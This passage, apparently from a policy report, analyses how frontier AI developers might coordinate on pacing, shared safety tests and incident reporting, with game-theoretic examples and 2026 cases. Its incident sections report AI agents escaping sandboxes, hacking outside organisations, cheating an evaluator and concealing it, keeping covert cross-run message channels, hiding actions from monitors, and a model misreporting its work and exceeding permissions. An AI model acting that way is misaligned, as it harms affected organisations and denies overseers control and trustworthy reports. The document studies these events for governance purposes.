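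Secrecy already limits what outsiders can report. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for what it published. This did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on confidential information.

Some researchers reply that a check can be designed to reveal only whether a developer complied. Scher describes AI software that would read a company's code and report only violations. In the fingerprinting proposal, the inspector receives only hashes, and the company can monitor the inspector's cable to confirm that nothing else gets through. If such checks work, a developer can prove compliance while revealing little else, which makes the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe far less severe.

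Inspectors can trust a yes-or-no answer from software only if they know that it was run on all the code and that nobody manipulated the result. If the software reports a violation and the company denies it, somebody may still have to look at the code. Such checks suit precise rules, such as a limit on chip-hours, much better than a ban on capability research, because a yes or no is hard to trust when the rule is vague.

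### Which norms can rely on these checks

Verification is already cheap for some purposes, but much of what developers most want to know about one another cannot yet be verified.

| Cost of verification | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Cheap | A score on a fixed test, the number of chips at a declared site, whether chips are training a model or serving customers |
| Expensive in money, time or secrets | Thorough tests of the newest models, a full account of chip use, a search for undisclosed internal models |
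| Not yet possible at any price | The most that a model could do, the absence of hidden misconduct, the absence of small secret clusters, a reliable line between safety and capability research |

Shared evaluation relies mainly on repeating fixed tests. A developer can cheaply confirm a rival's published score if the two agree on the budget and on how to treat cheating. It can't confirm that the rival's model is safe, so developers would still have to trust one another to look hard for problems and publish what they found.

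Cheap technology helps least with the norm of sharing information about risks and incidents, because an unreported incident may leave no trace that outsiders can measure. Evaluators and whistleblowers could uncover some omissions, but developers will probably have to rely on trust for longer with this norm than with the other two.

Coordinated release is easy to check because anyone can see when a company puts a model on sale. Pacing is much harder to check because it also covers what happens before release. Inspectors with a good account of chip use could enforce a limit on large training runs, but to enforce a limit on capability research, they would have to judge what each experiment was for. Developers who want an agreement they can check would therefore do better to limit large training runs, even though some capability research could continue.

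## Free-riding on shared tests and safety information

Unlike a pacing agreement, under which developers hold something back, sharing tests and incident reports requires them to give something away. Each developer is therefore tempted to free-ride by using what the others share without contributing its own.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and nobody can be kept from using it. Published safety knowledge fits this definition. If a lab publishes a way to detect when a model is lying, its rivals can use the method the next day and the lab still has it. Before publication, the lab can keep the method to itself, so it has to decide first whether to pay for the knowledge and then whether to share it.

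### Who pays for the tests

Suppose a suite of safety tests costs 6 to build and is worth 4 to each of three labs. No lab will build it alone, because it would lose 2. But the suite is worth 12 to the three labs together, so they would gain 6 if they split the cost. Askell and colleagues expect companies to underinvest in this kind of work because much of the benefit goes to others.

If cheaper compute cuts the cost of building the suite to 3, a lab gains 1 by building it alone. If that lab publishes the suite, its rivals gain 4 each, so every lab would rather wait for another to build it. If the labs can't agree on which of them should build it, all three may wait. Suppose each lab builds with the same probability, set so that building and waiting have the same expected payoff.

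| Cost of the suite | Would a lab pay for it alone? | Chance that no lab builds it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | 100% |
| 3 | Yes | 65% |
| 1 | Yes | 13% |
| 0.3 | Yes | 2% |

Cheap compute therefore largely solves the problem of getting the tests built, but it doesn't give the lab that built them a reason to publish them. Publishing saves each rival the cost of building its own tests, and the lab gets nothing directly in return unless an accident at a rival would hurt it too.

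Labs might publish their tests if they expect others to do the same. Suppose three labs each need three test suites, covering hacking, biological weapons and deception, and each suite is worth 4 to each lab and costs 3 to build. If each lab builds one suite and publishes it, each gains 12 − 3, or 9. If all keep their work private, each has to build all three and gains 12 − 9, or 3. If one lab stopped publishing and the others stopped sharing with it, its gain would fall from 9 to 3.

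If each suite costs 0.3, that loss falls to 0.6. Cheap compute therefore weakens the threat that keeps the sharing norm in place, but it also makes the norm less valuable. The norm could fade as a result without doing much harm.

But the example assumes that each lab could have built the others' tests. In practice, tests depend on what their writers think to look for, so a lab that thinks of only half the ways a model can misbehave won't find the other half by buying more chips.

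### What each kind of information costs to share

Tests and methods are usually the easiest safety information to share, because a company can publish them without revealing much about its own models. The main drawback is that a test can become less reliable as it spreads, because there are more places where a model might find the answers. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and had concluded that the site might hold the solutions.

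A company that reports an incident can lose customers, face a lawsuit or draw a regulator's attention. Sharing progress in capabilities is even more damaging, because a rival that learns how the company improved its model can copy the improvement.

| Information | Main cost of sharing it | Effect of cheaper compute and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and methods | Staff time, and tests that wear out | Labs can build, run and repeat tests for less |
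| Incident reports | Reputation and liability | Labs find incidents sooner, but reporting them hurts as much as before |
| Capability progress | Competitive position | Little help, and rivals with more compute may copy faster |

### The 2025 cross-evaluation

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half, which covered four OpenAI models. Anthropic used long simulated conversations, much like those its later tool Petri produces. In nearly all cases, the AI model that scored the conversations had no indication of which model it was judging.

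OpenAI's o3 matched or beat Anthropic's best public models on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with drug recipes, bombs and attack plans more readily than Anthropic's researchers expected, often after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too much.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Of the models tested, these two were the best at following their original instructions when a user pushed against those instructions, but they resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) less well than o3 and o4-mini. On tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more false statements.

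Each company therefore published some results that favoured its rival, so the exercise is harder to dismiss as marketing. The comparisons are rough, though. OpenAI's testers originally wrote some of their prompts to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so Claude may have weaknesses that those prompts don't reveal. Anthropic could not use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, and it left out OpenAI's o3-pro because Anthropic's software didn't support that model.

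The exercise was useful mainly because Anthropic and OpenAI had thought of different things to test. Anthropic's tests included whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and OpenAI valued these less conventional scenarios. Bowman and colleagues argue that no single team can explore all the productive ideas for such tests. Developers would therefore still benefit from each other's ideas if compute became cheaper.

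The two companies shared little with each other. Both tested models already on sale, using the access any software developer can buy, though each relaxed some of its safety filters for the other. The exercise did not cover unreleased models or training methods. OpenAI found the tests "overall straightforward to run" and thought common software would make the next round easier.

Trust was a bigger obstacle to joint testing than compute. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude shortly after the tests, alleging that OpenAI had used Claude data for competitive purposes. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher involved in the tests, still hoped that joint testing would become regular.

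A year later, the two companies were negotiating a legally binding version. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* repeats a September 2026 report by The Information that each company would get access to the other's commercial models and agree not to keep data from its tests. The second term addresses the kind of misuse Anthropic had alleged. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, cautions that the companies had not completed the agreement and that its details could change.

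An outsider can also supply a shared test without any agreement among developers. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, pays for its own public assessments of many companies' models and decides what to publish, so developers can't block the release of a poor result. One assessment measured how often models exploited flaws in a test's scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

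Someone still has to pay Gray Swan's costs. The company has also developed 12 safety tests jointly with Nvidia, whose open-weight model scored among the worst in the assessment. That result suggests Nvidia didn't get favourable treatment, but a tester that depends on the companies it ranks will always be asked whether it favours them.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The main channel for private exchanges is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit founded in 2023. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all of its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share certain safety information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what it covers:

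- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks and corrupted training data
- threats, such as signs that someone is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model's ability to act autonomously.

Members may use what they receive only for safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing tests. American competition law is another reason for the narrow scope, because sharing information about technical threats is legally safer than discussing release dates, according to the analysis on Mondaq.

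Outsiders know little about how much the members of the Frontier Model Forum share. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 mentions collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols, but doesn't give the number of exchanges or name the companies that contributed. A member that only took information would look the same from outside as one that supplied most of it. The members themselves can presumably tell, since a company that never contributes would stand out among six.

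Most of the examples in the update are things a company can share without giving much away. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's, and reporting it reveals little about how a company trains its models. None of the examples is clearly a new capability, although the agreement covers dangerous capabilities.

Sharing is also easier when the companies have a common opponent. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect unauthorised attempts, especially by Chinese companies, to copy their models by distillation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that OpenAI confirmed its involvement, while the other two declined to comment. US officials estimate that such copying costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit. The companies also warn that copies may lack safeguards.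 But each has a commercial reason to take part, so their cooperation here doesn't show that they would share information when doing so would harm their own interests.

The Frontier Model Forum recognises this limit. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, warns that sharing loses its value quickly if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm. The Forum wants to keep voluntary exchanges separate from legal reporting duties, so that telling a rival about a near miss doesn't oblige a company to tell a regulator. This is sensible if companies would otherwise share nothing, but it also suits the Forum's members, which are the companies that would have to report.

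### How long developers kept incidents to themselves

Two incidents in 2026 show where the delays come from. In May, Gemini broke into systems at three companies during tests run by the security firm Irregular. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data.

| | Gemini test | Medicare portal |
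|---|---|---|
| Break-in | May | 19 June |
| Developer knew | Late July, from Irregular | By 12 August, from its own review |
| Developer told those affected | Date not public | 10 September |
| Public learned | 18 September | Late September |

According to The Tribune's *Google's Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*, Google kept the incident from the public for about seven weeks after learning of it, and confirmed it only when The Wall Street Journal asked. It argued that disclosure was unnecessary because the model had stopped without doing damage. Google did inform the three companies and the federal authorities.

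The same fault in Irregular's tests had led to break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Irregular told the developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, and the other three went public before Google did. Developers with much the same information therefore made different choices about disclosure. Rivals need such reports. If one developer had noticed the fault in May and warned the rest, they could have checked their own tests two months earlier.

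In the Medicare case, OpenAI took 54 days to record the break-in and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia. It emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff at the responsible agency didn't check until the following afternoon. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents released by the government, adds that the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. The government was also slow, but its delays were shorter than OpenAI's.

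Cheap compute could shorten the first of OpenAI's delays. The company found the break-in while reviewing billions of test and training runs, more than any human team could read, and cheaper AI models could search such records continuously. That reasoning doesn't apply to the 29-day delay, because OpenAI already knew that something had happened.

OpenAI may have spent some of that time working out what the agent did. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes Sam Altman as saying that the company was trying to balance openness with "gaining a clear understanding from petabytes of agent activity logs". A company with that many incidents can't fully investigate every one before it reports any. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning on the first day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, conceded to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in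 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he also promised immediate notification in future and supported mandatory reporting.

Two cases can't show how often developers withhold incidents, since nobody can count the incidents that never became public. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent researchers and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already require developers to report incidents, so GovAI concludes that those rules have important gaps.

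### Making incident reports cheaper to give

Near misses are especially easy to keep quiet because there is no victim to complain. They may also be the most useful incidents to share. Krell, the security specialist, points out that an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news, although other companies running similar agents would want to know about it.

Suppose each of five labs has one near miss a year. Reporting it does the lab 4 units of harm through lost reputation and legal risk, and prevents 3 units of harm at each of the other four labs. If all five report, each gains 12 from the others' reports and loses 4 from its own, for a net gain of 8. A lab that stays silent while the others report keeps the full 12. The others would like to exclude it, but they can't tell whether it is hiding a near miss or had none to report.

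Suppose a lab loses 4 by reporting, but would lose the whole 12 if the others found out that it hadn't. It then reports only if the chance of discovery is at least one in three. If a confidential exchange reduces the loss from reporting to 1, a chance of one in 12 is enough. Evaluators and whistleblowers therefore encourage reporting by raising the chance of discovery, and confidentiality adds to their effect by lowering the chance needed.

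In August 2026, a group of more than 120 technology organisations led by Nvidia proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Under the draft, members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, warn affected organisations promptly and analyse the causes together. No single vendor would control the findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* quotes the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, as saying that the industry has no widely adopted framework for sharing such failures in confidence. SAFE was still a proposal. When reports are confidential, customers and voters learn less about which companies have the most accidents, so those companies have less reason to improve.

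### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Companies that share everything may learn how close their rivals are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race between two teams, that knowledge raised the average risk of disaster from 33% to 42%, though results differed widely between close races and one-sided ones.

A leader that knows only its own capability, on the model's scale of 0 to 2, chooses a safety level of half that capability. If it also knows its rival's capability, it can choose a safety level equal to its lead, up to the maximum of 1, and still win.

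| Leader's capability | Rival's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.7 | 10% | 90% |
| 1.8 | 1.0 | 10% | 20% |
| 1.8 | 0.6 | 10% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 0.9 | 50% | 90% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 50% | 20% |

Sharing makes the leader safer only if the rival has less than half its capability. The leading AI developers seem much closer than that, so news of each other's progress would more often be harmful.

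The model probably exaggerates the effect, because in it the developer with even the slightest advantage is certain to win. When luck also matters, a developer gains less by cutting safety to get just ahead. In the earlier example of two equal labs, giving up half its safety compute raised a lab's chance of winning only from 50% to 51.4%, so learning that the race was close would give it little reason to cut safety.

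This result is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because the two models describe different situations. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have made no promises, so a team that learns about its rival can use that information only to adjust how it races. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may be pacing, and each then needs to see whether the other has started to race.

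Whether developers should reveal their progress depends on whether they have agreed to limit it. Without an agreement, a developer that announces it is just behind the leader may push the leader to cut corners on safety. Once there is an agreement, secrecy would help a developer hide violations. Developers would do better to agree on limits before sharing their progress.

Developers also have to reveal less to show compliance than to compare their progress. If they agreed not to train above a certain capability level, an embedded evaluator could confirm that each company was below it without revealing how far below, so rivals wouldn't learn how close the race was. This works only if the evaluator can measure capability well enough to apply the limit, and if rivals trust the evaluator to report violations promptly.

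## Whether developers hold back on their own

Several AI developers paused training or withheld a model in 2026, although no binding agreement limited how fast they could advance. If developers did this reliably, they would have less need for norms about pacing and release. The evidence comes from two experiments that tested whether people and language models hold back in a simplified race, and from a handful of real cases that year.

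### A race in which each player could watch the other

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each person ran an imaginary company in a race against one other person. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points each round.

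| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. The winner, or both players after a tie, then risked a setback that would wipe out all their points from the race. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who had chosen Unsafe every time, and half that for a player who had chosen it half the time.

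These rules give the following expected points in a race of average length if each player sticks to one choice throughout.

| Player's choice, rival's choice | 10% group | 60% group | 90% group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

In the 10% group, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. In the other two groups, a player does best by matching the rival's choice, as in the assurance game. A player in the 60% group would need to be 68% sure that the rival would choose Safe before doing the same, while a player in the 90% group would need to be only 3% sure.

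Players could also switch between Safe and Unsafe, which makes restraint much harder to sustain. A player who chooses Unsafe just once against a rival who is Safe for nine rounds finishes half a step ahead, and the slightest lead wins everything, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Even in the 90% group, one Unsafe choice in nine carries only a 10% risk, so the player can expect 99 points instead of 59.

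The next table compares people's choices from the second round on with the predictions of a model by Fernández Domingos and Han. Each player in the model always plays Safe, always plays Unsafe, or starts with one of the two and then copies the rival's last move. Strategies that earn more points spread through the population.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices by people | Unsafe choices in the model |
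|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 55.8% | 98.0% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 1.9% |

People took fewer risks than the model predicted when the danger was low and far more when it was high. Fernández Domingos and Han had expected people in the 90% group to choose more safely than those in the 60% group, but the two groups behaved almost identically. A separate test of how much people liked to gamble didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added it later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was not statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for nationality and for how paired players influenced each other.

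The players had better verification than any AI developer has. After every round, each saw the rival's choice, points, accumulated risk and position, free and without error. They still chose Unsafe more than half the time, which suggests that watching a rival is not enough to produce restraint. However, the players could not make agreements, and so faced no fines for breaking them. The experiment therefore tests cheap verification of conduct only when there is no agreement to check that conduct against.

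### How players responded to each other

The rival's last move predicted behaviour better than the level of risk did. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it. A player who would otherwise choose Unsafe 45% of the time would then choose it about 66% of the time.

Part of this effect may come from some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, which allows for such differences, the effect of the rival's move is less than half as large and narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

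The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter in one analysis (p = 0.048). The effect was weaker and no longer significant when the player's first choice of the race was left out (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a larger lead was, if anything, associated with slightly more risk-taking.

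Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they describe the findings as exploratory. They also caution that one player's move may not have caused the other's. The setback cost only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI accident can also hurt rivals and the public. The experiment can't show whether that would make people more careful, out of concern for others, or less careful, because others bear part of the loss.

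Even so, the results fit the assurance game better than a fixed appetite for risk. If developers respond to each other as these players seemed to, each is more likely to hold back when others do and to rush when others rush. A norm would then matter most at the start of a race, before any developer has given the others a reason to hurry.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

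| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

Results differ so much between models that a researcher could get almost any answer by choosing a different one. GPT-5.4-nano closely matches the human average, but Pham and colleagues found that people varied much more from one another than copies of the same model did.

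The wording of the instructions also changed the results. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of rounds when leading and 33% when last. When the researchers told it that its executive had a strong taste for gambling, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%).

A sensible-looking series of moves doesn't prove that a model weighed the risks, because the model may not be keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. This model was not among the seven, and larger ones might do better.

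The study can't show how real companies would behave, because a language model in a game has no investors, customers or staff and loses nothing when it suffers a setback. Paying people £2 to act as executives has some of the same weaknesses, so the conduct of actual developers is more informative, even though there are few cases.

### OpenAI's pauses after its agents escaped

The longest chain of incidents in 2026 began inside OpenAI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings of a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's training and cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They also exchanged messages between runs that should have stayed separate. After OpenAI wiped the agents'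 message board, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting.

OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. The company announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, which Hugging Face had detected about a week earlier, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

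OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The company put the pause at two weeks. It launched its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, so customers saw little sign of a slowdown.

OpenAI paused a second time on 20 September, after a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the software, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October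 without internet access.

OpenAI kept selling models during the pause. It also released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same week OpenAI announced its pause, so Anthropic may not have known about the pause at the time.

Outsiders had few ways to check any of this. OpenAI explained the new defences in *Securing our frontier model training environment* on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. A rival relying on public announcements would have learned that the pause was over only after a delay twice as long as the pause itself. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The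 Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

One developer's disclosure prompted another to act. After OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test records and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, and later a fourth. It published the first three on 30 July. Anthropic also paused some of its training environments that summer without being asked, but it might not have looked for the problem so soon if OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

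### Models kept back because of what they might do

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for developing potentially dangerous models, and dropped its pledge to pause alone. Yet by Amodei's account, it began holding back Claude Mythos at the same time. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a restricted group, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Amodei wrote in October that the company had waited until June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", Tech Trenches reports.

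He wrote this months later while defending his company, and no outsider has confirmed what it lost by waiting. If he is right, a developer can give up a lot without having promised to. But restraint that nobody can predict does little to reassure rivals, and dropping a pledge makes them less confident even if the developer remains careful.

Tech Trenches also mentions a pledge from Anthropic to slow down only if every rival did the same. It argued in June that the company would never have to keep the pledge, because some rival would always refuse. A conditional promise like this might work well in an assurance game between two developers, but among six, a single refusal releases the other five.

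On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, because the model had failed to meet its standards. In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Jain also said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

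Customers had their own reason to dislike such a model, since an assistant that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna on sale, and Gray Swan has since tested a GPT-6.2 Astra, so the decision probably delayed OpenAI by a few months at most. The case supports Zuckerberg's argument that developers have commercial reasons to make models do what people ask, but it is weaker evidence that they would hold back over dangers customers wouldn't notice.

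### A delay that no accident caused

Anthropic came closest to voluntary pacing when it delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January 2027. Amodei wrote that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted to protect its model weights better and improve the new model's alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior leaders. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei could extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

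At the same time, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It barred any new model that advances the frontier from helping to develop more capable ones for the first 14 days. Safety research is exempt from the 14-day rule, and Tech Trenches points out that the company itself decides what counts as safety research.

Anthropic kept selling its models and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Chips that it doesn't use to train a new model can serve customers or run safety experiments, so delaying a training run may cost less at first than withdrawing a product. The larger loss comes later, if the next model arrives after a rival's.

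Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as saying the setbacks had led to "costly delays". Investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day he published the essay. However, an index provider was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy. Investors may also have already accounted for the delay, which the October prospectus had mentioned.

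Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If that count is right, neither OpenAI's cancelled release nor Anthropic's delay led Google, the third large developer, to wait.

### What caused the restraint

The table sets out the five best-documented cases.

| Action | Cause | Length | Releases around the same time |
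|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training, August | Its own accident | Two weeks | GPT-6 Astra, soon afterwards |
| OpenAI pauses training, September | Its own accident | 11 days | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos | Concern about the model's abilities | February to June | Anthropic says it lost much of its lead |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own tests | October release cancelled | Four Gemini 4 models, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
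| Anthropic delays training | A higher safety standard it set itself | At least six weeks | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, some of the Gemini 4 models |

Anthropic's paused training environments belong with the accidents, and Meta's delay of its Muse agent belongs with the concerns about a particular model.

None of these developers said a law had required it to stop. Securities law may have required Anthropic to tell investors about its delay, but it did not cause the delay. Fear of future regulation or lawsuits could have influenced developers in several cases, especially after the Hugging Face incident, and a company has little reason to admit that.

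Of the motives for holding back, regard for a shared norm is the hardest to find. Anthropic's November delay is the best candidate, since it followed Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down, and Anthropic would have looked foolish if it had ignored its own advice. Better protection for the model's weights also serves Anthropic commercially, because a thief could otherwise copy the product. Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He also argues that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

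Amodei thinks good practices can spread without an agreement. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few people do this, he says, those companies take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that applicants may praise a practice just to fit in, which would mislead rivals about how much it matters. The method also suits visible practices, such as publishing safety research, better than it suits slowing development, because a researcher who wants to build the best model may prefer an employer that isn't slowing down.

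### What this means for coordinated release

The cases suggest that developers will hold back a particular model, or stop a particular kind of training, when they have found something wrong with it. They don't need a norm for this, because they have their own reasons to repair a test environment they know leaks or not to sell a model that disobeys users.

These reasons don't produce a common pace. Each developer chose when to stop and when to start again. OpenAI's two pauses together lasted less than a month, about as long as it took to repair its systems, and it kept releasing products. Amodei's reason for restraint is that AI in general is advancing faster than safety work, and no company can fix that by repairing its own systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues write, "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." In Gan's model, one developer's restraint does somewhat more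 than this suggests, but still achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would.

None of this shows what the same companies would do if verification were cheap, because nobody has observed OpenAI and Anthropic both with and without reliable checks. If Anthropic's delay had been easy to confirm, Google might have waited too, or it might have seen a chance to get ahead. The players in the experiment could also have gone either way, since they seemed to copy both caution and recklessness.

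The record is also selective. Companies announce pauses that make them look responsible, and they may stop training for technical reasons and later describe it as caution. A developer could also have cancelled a dangerous project without the public ever hearing of it. Six or seven cases from three companies, in one unusual year that included a share sale and a string of accidents, can't support a general estimate of how often developers hold back.

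### If others had joined in

Rather than acting alone, developers could all pause when one of them does. This would have made most sense in the summer of 2026 for the four developers affected by the fault in Irregular's tests. If all four had stopped using such tests as soon as one of them found the fault, none would have fallen behind the others, and they could have shared the work of repairing it. Instead, each learned of the problem and responded separately.

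A joint pause would have made less sense for GPT-6.1 Astra. Its tendency to exceed its instructions may have come from how OpenAI trained it, in which case Anthropic and Google had nothing to fix. Developers can't tell whether a problem affects their own models until they know what went wrong, so a joint pause depends on the norm of sharing information about incidents.

Developers in a joint pause would also need to know when the pause was over. Suppose Anthropic and Google had stopped training in September along with OpenAI. If they had relied on OpenAI's public statements, they would have waited for three weeks after OpenAI resumed, and they would probably not have agreed to a second pause. An evaluator inside OpenAI could have told them the same day, if its contract allowed it. Cheap verification would therefore help a joint pause more than a pause by one developer, which doesn't depend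 on trust between developers.

Even short pauses could gain considerable time. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer with a three-month lead would give up half of it by waiting six weeks alone, but if its American rivals waited too, it would keep its whole lead over them and only developers elsewhere would gain on it. Amodei puts Chinese models six to 12 months behind, so a six-week pause would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that gap.

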